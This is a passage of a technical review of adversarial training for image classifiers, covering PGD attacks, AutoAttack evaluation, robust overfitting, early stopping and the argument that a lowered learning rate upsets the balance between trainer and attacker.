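# Balancing model fitting capacity and attack strength in adversarial training

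## Adversarial training as a contest between an attacker and a trainer

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, usually an image classifier, to give the right answer even when someone has altered its input to make it fail. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples. The change to a colour photograph can be too small for a person to notice and still make an otherwise accurate network misclassify it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The network got 99.2% of the test digits right, but only 6.4% when a simple attack could shift each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

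Adversarial training defends a model against adversarial examples by training on them. A perturbation that causes an error with the current weights may not cause one after the next update, so the training program has to keep making new examples. It does so by alternating between two short optimisation routines, the attacker and the trainer. The attacker alters each input to raise the model's loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The trainer then changes the model's weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs. This is a contest only in the figurative sense that the two routines push the loss in opposite directions.

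Adversarial training works, but *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that robustness on new images tends to fall late in training. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) attributes this fall to an imbalance in which the trainer can fit more than the attacker can counter. Judging that claim requires a fairly exact understanding of what the attacker and the trainer each do and which settings control them.

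### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues set up adversarial training as one problem inside another. The inner problem gives W, the highest loss that the attacker can cause on a single image:

$$W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The outer problem is to keep W low on average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\, W(\theta, x, y)$$

Here x is an image, stored as a list of pixel values, and y is its correct label, both drawn from the data distribution 𝒟. The network's weights are θ, and the perturbation δ is a list of changes, one per pixel value. The set 𝒮 contains every perturbation the attacker may use. In most of this literature, that means every δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε, where ε is the perturbation radius. L is the loss, nearly always cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model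 assigns to the correct class. The inner maximum finds the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss on each image, 𝔼 averages that loss over images, and the outer minimum finds the weights that make the average lowest.

The formula is appealing because a small inner maximum guarantees robustness. If the cross-entropy stays below log 2 for every allowed perturbation of an image, the correct class always has more than half the probability, so no allowed attack can change the answer. But nobody can average over 𝒟, so programs minimise a sum over the training images instead, which is the version Rice and colleagues write. Low worst-case loss on those images does not guarantee low worst-case loss on others.

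### One training step

A step begins with a batch of images, typically 128. The attacker goes first, and the usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD). For each image it starts from a random perturbation within the radius, computes how the loss would change with each pixel value, and moves every value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\!\left(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x} L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{(t)},\, y)\right)$$

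The clipping brings back any value that has left the permitted range. PGD-k repeats the move k times.

The standard settings are ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, which mean a limit of 8 levels and steps of 2 on the usual 0-to-255 scale. If a pixel's original value is 100 and the attack starts there, four upward steps take it to the limit of 108, and a fifth has no effect. From a random start at the opposite limit, 92, reaching 108 takes eight steps, so PGD-10 can move any pixel value across the whole permitted range with two steps to spare. Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, so a value moves by the full 2 levels even if it has little effect on the loss.

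The trainer then holds the altered images fixed, computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a small step against that gradient. This is ordinary stochastic gradient descent, with the learning rate setting the step size. The update does not use the original images. For the next batch, the attacker starts again from random perturbations and works against the new weights.

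Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because every attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Training with PGD-10 makes about eleven such pairs of passes per update, while ordinary training makes one. Wang and colleagues report that training for 1,000 epochs on 50,000 small images took three days and 14 hours on one graphics card.

### Neither side solves its problem exactly

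Ten gradient steps may not find the worst perturbation, because the loss has many separate peaks within the permitted range. To check how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The peaks it found were far apart but had similar loss values, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD gets close to the best a gradient-based attack can do, though, as they acknowledge, higher peaks may exist that gradients do not lead to.

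The trainer's step rests on an approximation too. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a continuously differentiable loss and an exact maximum, but common network components make the loss non-differentiable at some points, and PGD is not guaranteed to find the exact maximum. The justification in practice is empirical, since Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked training images fall steadily anyway.

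*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) argues that the trainer and the attacker should not share a loss. The goal is to reduce classification error, and cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on that error. Lowering an upper bound makes sense for the trainer, but the attacker should raise a lower bound. For example, suppose one perturbation of an image leaves the correct class with probability 0.40 and spreads the rest evenly over nine others. The loss is 0.92, and the image is still classified correctly. Another perturbation leaves the correct class with 0.45 and gives one rival 0.55. The loss is only 0.80, but the image is misclassified. An attacker that maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation and misses the error. The paper proposes that the attacker instead maximise the amount by which a wrong class outscores the correct one. *Algorithms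 for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the same argument.

Wang and colleagues keep the shared cross-entropy loss but define the players as the two algorithms actually run, PGD and gradient descent, each with its own settings. This definition matters for all their later claims. Changing a setting changes a player, even though the min-max formula stays the same.

### The usual test setting and how to measure robustness

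Most results on robust overfitting come from nearly the same experiment. The dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour, 32 by 32 pixels, and divided into ten classes. The network is PreActResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, or the much larger WideResNet-34-10, which has 34 layers and ten times the usual width. The training attack is PGD-10 with the radius and step size given above. Training lasts 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops by a factor of 10 at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

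Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack. The robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images. Robust accuracy means little unless the attack is named. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural accuracy of 87.3%. At ε = 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against PGD-7 and 45.8% against PGD-20. Each robust accuracy is an upper bound on the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, so the lowest is the most informative.

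Even PGD-20 can greatly overestimate a model's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attribute this to two features of PGD. The first is its fixed step size, which makes the loss level off after a few iterations, so adding more does not help much. The second is the cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that it rounds to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Larger output scores can cause this without changing any of the model's decisions. On one published CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% natural accuracy, an improved PGD attack on cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 79.67%, but the true figure was 40.22% or lower.

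That lower number comes from AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that Croce and Hein put together:

- PGD on cross-entropy, with a step size that halves when progress stalls;
- the same method aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that does not change when the output scores grow or shrink together;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's output scores and no gradients.

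An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 published models without adjusting it to any of them. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. They recommend the set as a minimum test and do not claim that it finds every weakness.

In the standard setting, accuracy is moderately lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. Wang and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 with plain PGD-10, and the checkpoint that did best on validation data scored 52.51% under PGD-20 and 47.51% under AutoAttack. The two measures can also rank methods differently. In the same comparison, the method with the highest PGD-20 accuracy, 58.48%, scored 50.70% under AutoAttack, behind two methods that scored below 57% under PGD-20. Because training methods often differ by only a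 point or two, AutoAttack is the safer measure for comparing them.

### Robust and non-robust features

Why do tiny perturbations work at all? The account that Wang and colleagues build on comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

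$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it remains useful after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It helps predict the class, but a small perturbation can reverse it.

Their main experiment tested whether such features carry real information. They chose a random wrong class for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier predicted that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled as ships, for example. A new network trained on it still reached 63.3% accuracy on normal test images, compared with 95.3% for training on normal data and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every class had one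 fixed wrong label, so the visible content consistently indicated the wrong class, and accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that correlate with the classes in normal images.

Adversarial examples need not all work this way, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish adversarial bugs, which exploit blind spots of one particular network and mostly fail on copies trained from other random starting weights. Simple image changes such as flips, crops and small rotations returned about 86% of a set of these bugs to their original class, compared with 4.5% of ordinary PGD examples. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, they found that an attack needed a radius of around 32/255 to manipulate predictive features substantially. This is a problem for Wang and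 colleagues' account, because the standard training attack has a quarter of that radius.

Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test. They attacked the training images of a partly trained robust model at radius 16/255, kept the attacked images that fooled it, gave them the wrong labels the model had chosen, and continued with ordinary training. Natural accuracy settled above 55%, whereas it fell to about 10% with random labels. So the successful attacks contained class information, though at twice the standard radius.

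Another objection is that non-robust features may not be general. According to Wang and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found them far less useful than robust features in self-supervised learning, where the network trains without labels. Wang and colleagues reply that, for their explanation to hold, these features only have to be useful for classification, which seems fair.

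### Capacity, fitting ability and attack strength

Model capacity is what a network of a given size and architecture could represent with the best choice of weights. Robust classification needs more capacity than ordinary classification because the decision boundary has to avoid a small box around each image, not just the image itself. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every image, although these networks could learn the ordinary task well enough.

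Fitting ability is narrower than capacity: it is what the trainer can get the network to fit under its current settings, above all the learning rate. Wang and colleagues formally define it as the set of functions that robustly classify the attacked training images and whose weights are attainable under a given training configuration. The difference shows up in a training curve that Mądry and colleagues published for CIFAR-10, where the loss on attacked training images drops sharply each time the learning rate goes down. The architecture stays the same throughout, so capacity cannot have changed.

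Attack strength depends on the radius, the number of steps, the step size and the objective that the attack maximises, and these interact. At a radius of 16/255 with steps of 2/255, crossing the permitted range takes sixteen steps, but PGD-10 takes only ten. Wang and colleagues therefore increase the number of steps roughly in proportion to the radius, to about 20 at 16/255. Too few steps can make training fail altogether. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large radii, networks trained only against a single-step attack had no robustness to PGD. Researchers who strengthen the training attack normally leave the test attack at 8/255, so any gain in robust accuracy has to come from what the model learned.

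## Robust overfitting and how it is measured

Robust overfitting is easiest to see in a plot of robust accuracy after each epoch, with one curve for the training images and one for the test images. In the standard CIFAR-10 experiment, both curves climb slowly for 100 epochs and jump when the learning rate first drops. Robust training accuracy then keeps rising until the end, while robust test accuracy soon peaks and then declines. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, found the peak of one 200-epoch run at epoch 108. The usual measure of robust overfitting is the robust test accuracy of the best checkpoint minus that of the final one.

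### The 2020 experiments

Rice and colleagues found this fall in robust accuracy when they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a 28-layer Wide ResNet ten times the usual width. Against PGD-10 at a radius of 8/255, robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate drop, but rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Natural error, measured on unaltered images, fell slightly from 13.9% to 13.4%, so neither it nor the training loss revealed the increase in robust error.

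They then looked for the same pattern on three other datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They also tried a second limit on the attacker. The limit described so far, ℓ∞, caps the change to each pixel value separately. The second, ℓ2, caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. In the table, "best" is the lowest robust test error of any checkpoint, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs.

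| Dataset | Limit | Best robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 |

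On the three datasets of small images, the rise is smaller for ℓ2 attacks than for ℓ∞ attacks. On ImageNet it is larger, but the ImageNet rows need some caution. Rice and colleagues continued training published models instead of training from scratch, and the final robust error had a standard deviation of almost 9 points over the last five epochs. Natural error also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5% in the ℓ∞ case, so some of the 22.8-point rise is probably a general loss of accuracy rather than a loss of robustness in particular.

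Robust overfitting can begin before the learning rate drops. On SVHN, where training started at a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, robust test error began to rise before the first drop, and in the ℓ2 case it rose after the ninth epoch. Rice and colleagues suggest that 0.01 was already low enough for robust overfitting to begin. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not remove it on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues trained at radii from 2/255 to 8/255 and saw much milder robust overfitting at 2/255.

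The fall does not appear to be an artefact of measuring with PGD. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs and tested both checkpoints with two attacks. Robust accuracy fell by 9.02 points under PGD-40 and by 9.68 points under AutoAttack. Changing the optimiser does not seem to eliminate the fall either. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports late falls in several runs with Muon, a newer alternative to ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

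*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracked the individual test images that were robust at the best checkpoint but not at the last. The final model still classified the unaltered images correctly, but it had lost the margin that protected them from an attack.

### Three things that robust overfitting is not

The robust generalisation gap is the difference between robust accuracy on training and test images at one moment, while robust overfitting is a fall in robust test accuracy as training continues. A larger gap therefore does not necessarily mean more overfitting. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) reports both measures for the same network trained with different activation functions (the simple nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input), with the best checkpoint chosen on validation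 data. On CIFAR-100, the network with ReLU, the usual choice, finished with a robust accuracy of 79.87% on training images and 18.81% on test images, a gap of 61.06 points. Its robust test accuracy had fallen by 7.10 points from the best checkpoint. With LiSHT, the gap was wider, at 74.96 points, but the fall was only 3.86 points.

A narrow gap is not evidence of good robustness, either. On CIFAR-10, replacing ReLU with a smoother function, SiLU, cut the gap from 33.21 points to 7.24, but final robust test accuracy barely changed, at 49.25% with ReLU and 48.91% with SiLU. The gap narrowed because the SiLU network fitted the attacked training images less well.

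Robust overfitting also differs from textbook overfitting, in which a model that is too complex for its data does worse on new examples. This is mostly not a problem for deep networks trained on unaltered images. Test error may rise as a network approaches the size at which it can fit all its training data, but it falls again beyond that size, a pattern known as double descent. Longer training usually helps too, so people generally train these networks for as long as is practical.

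Rice and colleagues tested whether double descent could explain robust overfitting by training Wide ResNets of many different widths. Robust test error at the end of training did follow a double-descent curve. It fell steadily beyond a width factor of about 5, well before the networks could fit all the attacked training images. At a width factor of 10, the best and final errors were 43.2% and 51.4%. At 20, the largest that fitted on their hardware, they were 41.8% and 48.8%, so the error of the wider network still rose by 7 points between the two checkpoints. Extra training raised the error even though extra width lowered it, so complexity alone cannot explain robust overfitting if both count as extra complexity. The double-descent curve may also depend on the activation function, because Singla and colleagues did not find it with SiLU.

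Catastrophic overfitting, named in *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), is a separate failure that occurs in models trained against a single-step attack and is far more abrupt than robust overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) records a run in which validation accuracy against PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, while the model continued to resist the single-step attack. Testing the model on the training images with a stronger attack reveals this failure immediately, but the training images do not reveal robust overfitting, which occurs under the same attack used in training.

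### Early stopping and the comparison with TRADES

When robust accuracy falls late in training, the obvious response is to use the model from before the fall. This is called early stopping, although in practice people often run training to the end and keep the best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues showed that this choice could account for much of the apparent progress in the field.

Their main example was TRADES, then one of the leading methods. TRADES trains on unaltered images and penalizes any difference between the model's predictions on each image and on its attacked version. The TRADES paper had reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which most people took as a substantial improvement on plain PGD training. But that figure came from an early checkpoint, as the published code stopped training at epoch 76, one epoch after the learning rate dropped. When Rice and colleagues trained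 TRADES to convergence, its robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end.

They then selected the best checkpoint for plain PGD training too. With the same architecture and 20-step attack as in the TRADES paper, its robust error was 42.3%, slightly better than the published TRADES figure. Under their own slightly stronger attack, the robust error was 43.2% for plain PGD and 45.0% for TRADES. On this evidence, TRADES's lead came from when training stopped, not from its different loss. One weakness is that they chose the best checkpoints using the test set, which makes robust error look too low, but it does so for both methods.

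Since then, careful comparisons have reported results at both the best and last checkpoints. The choice of checkpoint matters for BETA, whose attacker maximises the lead of a wrong class instead of the cross-entropy. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, BETA is about level with its competitors at the best checkpoint and well ahead of them at the last, because its robustness does not fall late in training. Someone who saw only the last-checkpoint results would wrongly conclude that BETA produces much more robust models than its competitors can with early stopping.

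### The other remedies tried in 2020

Rice and colleagues also tried the standard remedies for overfitting, this time on the smaller PreActResNet-18:

- ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties, which add the sum of the absolute or squared weights to the loss;
- cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image;
- mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels;
- semi-supervised training, which added 500,000 unlabelled images that an ordinary classifier had labelled.

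For each of the first three they searched over a range of strengths and reported the one that worked best.

| Method | Best robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on validation data | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Semi-supervised training | 40.2 | 47.1 |

In the early-stopping row, "final" refers to the checkpoint selected using the validation images. The final figure for the ℓ2 penalty is uncertain, because an appendix to the paper gives 51.4% instead of 55.2%, but the 8.8-point rise printed beside the 51.4% fits 55.2%.

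Every remedy used without early stopping did worse than early stopping alone. The penalties fell short because weak ones left robust overfitting in place, while strong ones removed it only by preventing the model from fitting much at all, so that training and test error matched but were both high. Combining a remedy with early stopping did not help much either. The best checkpoints with cutout, mixup and the ℓ2 penalty were within 0.4 percentage points of early stopping alone, which is less than the sampling error of about half a point for a rate near 47% on 10,000 images.

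Extra images were the exception, with a best robust error of 40.2%. Rice and colleagues attribute the higher final average of 47.1% mostly to noise rather than robust overfitting. Robust test error varied across a range of almost 10 points from epoch to epoch, even after training error had levelled off, so choosing a good checkpoint was still necessary. The comparison is also not quite equal, because each epoch with the extra images took twice as much computation.

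So the conclusion in 2020 was that only more data clearly beat early stopping. Later methods did better, including some that used the same kinds of augmentation. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) combined them with weight averaging and reached 60.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra data.

### What early stopping costs

Choosing a checkpoint by its test accuracy lets the test set influence the model, so a fair evaluation of early stopping needs separate validation images. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the 50,000 training images for this purpose. The checkpoint that did best on them had a robust test error of 46.9%, while the lowest robust test error of any checkpoint was 46.7%. An error rate near 47% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, but much of that error cancels when checkpoints are compared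 on the same images. Attacking the validation images with PGD-10 after each epoch adds only about 2% to the computation.

The validation attack also has to match the kind of robustness the model needs. For models meant to resist several kinds of perturbation, *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* recommends choosing the checkpoint by the share of validation images it classifies correctly under all of them, rather than by its accuracy against one kind or on unaltered images.

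Early stopping can result in lower natural accuracy than training to the end. The ReLU network that Singla and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had a natural accuracy of 81.62% at its best checkpoint and 83.73% at the end, so choosing the more robust model meant losing about 2 points on unaltered images. But in the 400-epoch run of Wang, Pang and colleagues, natural accuracy fell along with robustness, from 84.41% to 82.18%, so the earlier checkpoint was better on both measures.

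The larger drawback of early stopping is that it gives up whatever longer training might have achieved. In that run the best checkpoint came at epoch 86, with 54.57% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and the remaining 314 epochs only made the model worse. Doubling the length of training to 800 epochs moved the best checkpoint to epoch 88 and lowered its accuracy to 53.13%. When Wang, Pang and colleagues added 20 million images from a generative model, keeping the number of images per epoch the same, robust accuracy no longer fell late in training, and longer training helped. Robust accuracy at the best checkpoint was 63.69% in a 400-epoch run and 67.31% in a 2,400-epoch run, where it came at epoch 2,358.

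## The argument that a lower learning rate upsets the balance

Ordinary training uses much the same networks, loss and learning-rate schedules as adversarial training, but it hardly overfits. Explanations carried over from ordinary training, such as double descent or the memorising of random labels, do not explain why only adversarial training should suffer from robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues infer that the cause must lie in the attacker, which is what differs between the two. They argue that while the learning rate is high, the trainer cannot fit everything the attacker adds to the images, and robust accuracy stays level. Once the rate drops, the trainer can fit these additions, and this teaches the model something false.

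### How fitting the attack could harm the model

At a learning rate of 0.1, robust accuracy on the training images rises and then levels off. Wang and colleagues describe this plateau as a balance. The attacker makes the model misclassify many images by adding non-robust features of another class, and the model classifies the rest correctly by relying on robust features. The model could only do better by also fitting the added features, which it fails to do with such large training steps. Smaller steps let it learn more complicated decision boundaries around individual training images, so robust training accuracy rises again after the learning rate is lowered, reaching 94.67% by epoch 1,000.

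The harm comes from what the model learns as it fits the attacked images. Suppose a training image shows a dog, and before the learning rate drops, the attacker adds a faint pattern, g, that is typical of cats. The model classifies the image as "cat", but the label is still "dog". When the trainer becomes able to fit this image, it makes g count as evidence for "dog". This is a false mapping, because g goes with cats in the data as a whole.

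Before the drop, an attack on a test image of a cat had to add dog patterns to change the model's answer to "dog". After the drop, the attack can add more of g, a cat pattern, and still move the model towards "dog". Gradient steps from a cat image should find such a perturbation more easily than one made of dog patterns, so more attacks succeed and robust test accuracy falls.

The formal version starts from the definition of fitting ability that Wang and colleagues use. For two classes labelled +1 and −1 and a training configuration t, it is the set

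$$\mathcal{H}_t=\Big\{f_\theta:\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} y\cdot f_\theta(x+\delta)\Big]>0,\ \ \theta\text{ attainable under }t\Big\}$$

A non-robust feature f is falsely memorised if it lies outside this set before the drop and inside it afterwards. The average covers only the 50,000 training images, so a feature can appear robust on them and still be non-robust on new images.

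The dog-and-cat story cannot be quite right as it stands, and Wang and colleagues call their own diagram of it over-simplified. If g counted as evidence for "dog" wherever it occurred, accuracy on unaltered cat images would suffer too, since they contain g naturally. But natural accuracy rises during robust overfitting, from 81.61% at the best checkpoint to 84.67% at the end in their standard run. Any false mapping must therefore be local, affecting attacked images much more than unaltered ones. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* gives a similar picture, in which the final model keeps the robust feature of a class but also memorises noise that an attack can use to override it. Wang and colleagues differ in claiming that the memorised patterns belong to the class the model used to mistake the image for, whereas noise need not belong to any class.

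### The learning rate as the trigger

Their best evidence concerns the learning rate, because they changed it directly. Robust overfitting had not occurred by the end of training when they kept the rate at 0.1 throughout, but when they lowered it at various epochs, robust overfitting followed each time. Long training alone therefore does not cause robust overfitting.

They then kept the attacker at PGD-10 and 8/255 and varied the decay factor at epoch 100 from 1 (no drop) to 20. Overfitting got worse as the factor increased. For a running average of the model's weights, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from the best to the final checkpoint by 0.05 points with a decay factor of 1.3, 0.23 with 1.5, 3.43 with 4 and 6.06 with 10.

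Severe overfitting also set in without a sudden drop in the learning rate, after about epoch 130 with cosine and linear schedules, which lower the rate gradually. The overfitting seems to depend on how low the rate gets, which also fits the early overfitting that Rice and colleagues saw on SVHN with a lower starting rate.

To explain why a low learning rate would favour non-robust features in particular, Wang and colleagues rely on a theoretical paper by Li, Wei and Ma (2019) about ordinary training. It found that small learning rates favour patterns that are hard to fit but generalise easily, and Wang and colleagues identify these patterns with non-robust features. They make this link by analogy and do not derive it. The analogy is awkward because the fitting they are trying to explain does not generalise to robust accuracy on test images.

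The learning-rate experiments also don't test the false mapping. A high rate prevents close fitting of every kind, so we would expect the same results under any explanation in which the damage comes from fitting attacked training images too closely.

### What the trainer fits after the drop

To test whether the trainer fits the attacker's additions only at a low learning rate, Wang and colleagues used PGD-20 at a radius of 16/255 to attack the training images against the model from epoch 60. They kept the altered images that this model misclassified, then measured how many of them checkpoints from epoch 150 onwards classified correctly. The later model got fewer than 25% right if the learning rate had stayed at 0.1, but most of them right if the rate had been lowered. This memorisation did not improve robustness on test images.

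This is good evidence that, at the low learning rate, the trainer fits attacked images it could not fit before, but weaker evidence of how it does so. A network could learn the right answer for the attacked dog by treating the cat pattern as a sign of a dog, or by recognising that particular photograph. Adding the same pattern to other images and checking the model's answers would help to distinguish these explanations, but none of the published tests does quite that.

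The argument also requires the attacker's additions to carry information about the wrong class. The evidence is the relabelling experiment, in which training on attacked images with the model's own wrong labels gave a natural accuracy above 55%. Wang and colleagues ran it from two checkpoints, at epochs 60 and 1,000, with similar results. They doubled the usual attack radius to 16/255 because the model at epoch 1,000 misclassified fewer than 2,700 training images under the standard attack, too few to train on. The stronger attack succeeded on 78.38% of the images at epoch 60 and 34.86% at epoch 1,000, so they drew samples of equal size.

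They consider the objection that the network could learn to connect the visible dog with the label "cat", because the attack does not aim at a chosen class and may turn dogs into "cat" more often than "ship". Their reply, which seems right, is that this would only lower accuracy on normal test images, where a visible dog should get the answer "dog".

Their control is less convincing. Accuracy collapsed when they trained with random labels, so they conclude that the 55% does not come from the accuracy the checkpoint already had. But the wrong labels in the main experiment were the checkpoint's own predictions, and training continued from that checkpoint. The network already predicted those labels, whereas random labels forced it to overwrite what it had learned. Some of the 55% could therefore be left over from adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem by training a new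 network on their relabelled images. This weakness in the control adds to the doubt that the findings of Crawford and colleagues raise about how far attacks at such radii manipulate predictive features.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues added non-robust features to the training images by running PGD in reverse, lowering the loss on each image instead of raising it, with a radius of at most 4/255. Starting from the checkpoint at epoch 100, before the learning rate drop, they continued adversarial training on the altered images for 10 epochs. They also trained on images with uniform random noise of the same size, to rule out the effect of merely shifting the data. After a drop in learning rate, robust test accuracy fell more when the added features were stronger. It fell much less without the drop.

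So non-robust features in the training images do more damage at a low learning rate. But lowering the loss on a dog image pushes the image towards "dog", so the added features already agree with the label. The experiment shows that memorising non-robust features does harm even without a false mapping, which supports the general idea better than the specific mechanism.

### Errors that run the other way

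If an attack can turn a cat into "dog" by adding cat patterns, the altered image should contain little that looks like a dog to a model without the false mapping. To test this, Wang and colleagues attacked test images at successive checkpoints after the learning rate drop, using PGD-10 at 8/255, and kept the ones each checkpoint misclassified. They then measured the share of these images for which the model from epoch 60 gave the same wrong answer. As predicted, this share shrank as overfitting grew worse.

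This measure could be interpreted another way, because it depends on how well an attack made for one network works on another. The late model differs more and more from the model at epoch 60, and attacks that exploit weaknesses specific to the late model would give the same result. A more precise test would check whether the early model becomes more confident that the altered cat is a cat.

Their second prediction is more unusual. If attacked dogs often became "cat" in training before the drop, the false mappings should run from cat patterns to "dog", and test cats should become "dog" more often after it. Write P for a table of error rates, in which the entry P<sub>ij</sub> is the share of attacked images of class i that the model assigns to class j. The prediction is that the training errors before the drop,

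$$P^{\text{train, before}}_{ij}$$

should correlate across pairs of classes with the change in the reverse test errors,

$$P^{\text{test, after}}_{ji}-P^{\text{test, before}}_{ji}$$

With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs. The correlation rose consistently after the drop, while without one it stayed close to zero.

The third result follows from the second. Before the drop, the error tables for training and test images had nearly the same lopsided pattern, with one class (frogs, in the usual numbering) especially vulnerable. If dogs in the test set were already misclassified as cats, and cats are now misclassified as dogs too, the table should become more symmetric. Wang and colleagues measured the asymmetry by the spectral norm of the difference between the table of error counts and its transpose, which is zero for a symmetric table. This norm fell from at least 350 before epoch 100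 to at most 150 after epoch 200. Both the correlation and the symmetry also appeared with the cosine and linear schedules.

They deserve credit for deriving these patterns from the explanation instead of fitting the explanation to them. Still, the patterns are correlational, and a more ordinary process could also produce them. At a high learning rate, each update moves the decision boundaries a long way, so a single checkpoint may happen to favour "cat" over "dog". Suppose 30% of attacked dogs are classified as "cat" at that checkpoint and 10% of attacked cats as "dog". If the learning rate drop lets the boundary settle in the middle, both rates might become 22%. Cat-to-dog errors would then have risen where dog-to-cat errors used to be common, and the table would be symmetric, without any false mapping.

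Wang and colleagues attribute the original lopsidedness to the dataset because the same pattern appears in both training and test images. But both tables come from the same model, so a boundary that leaned towards "cat" by chance would also show up in both. The run without a learning rate drop does not resolve the question, because its boundaries never settle. Averaging the error tables of many checkpoints from before the drop would help, because chance leanings would tend to cancel. Chance leanings do not account for the fall in robust accuracy, though they may account for part of the evidence about its mechanism. They also explain the symmetry better than they explain the correlation, because the symmetry appeared immediately after the drop, whereas the correlation kept growing.

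### Overfitting peaks near a radius of 10/255

If robust overfitting depends on the balance between trainer and attacker, changing the attacker should also affect it. Wang and colleagues kept the trainer's settings fixed and varied the training attack from none (ordinary training) to PGD-25 with a radius of 20/255. Robust overfitting grew with the radius up to about 10/255 and then shrank. Earlier work had suggested that it would keep getting worse as the attack got stronger.

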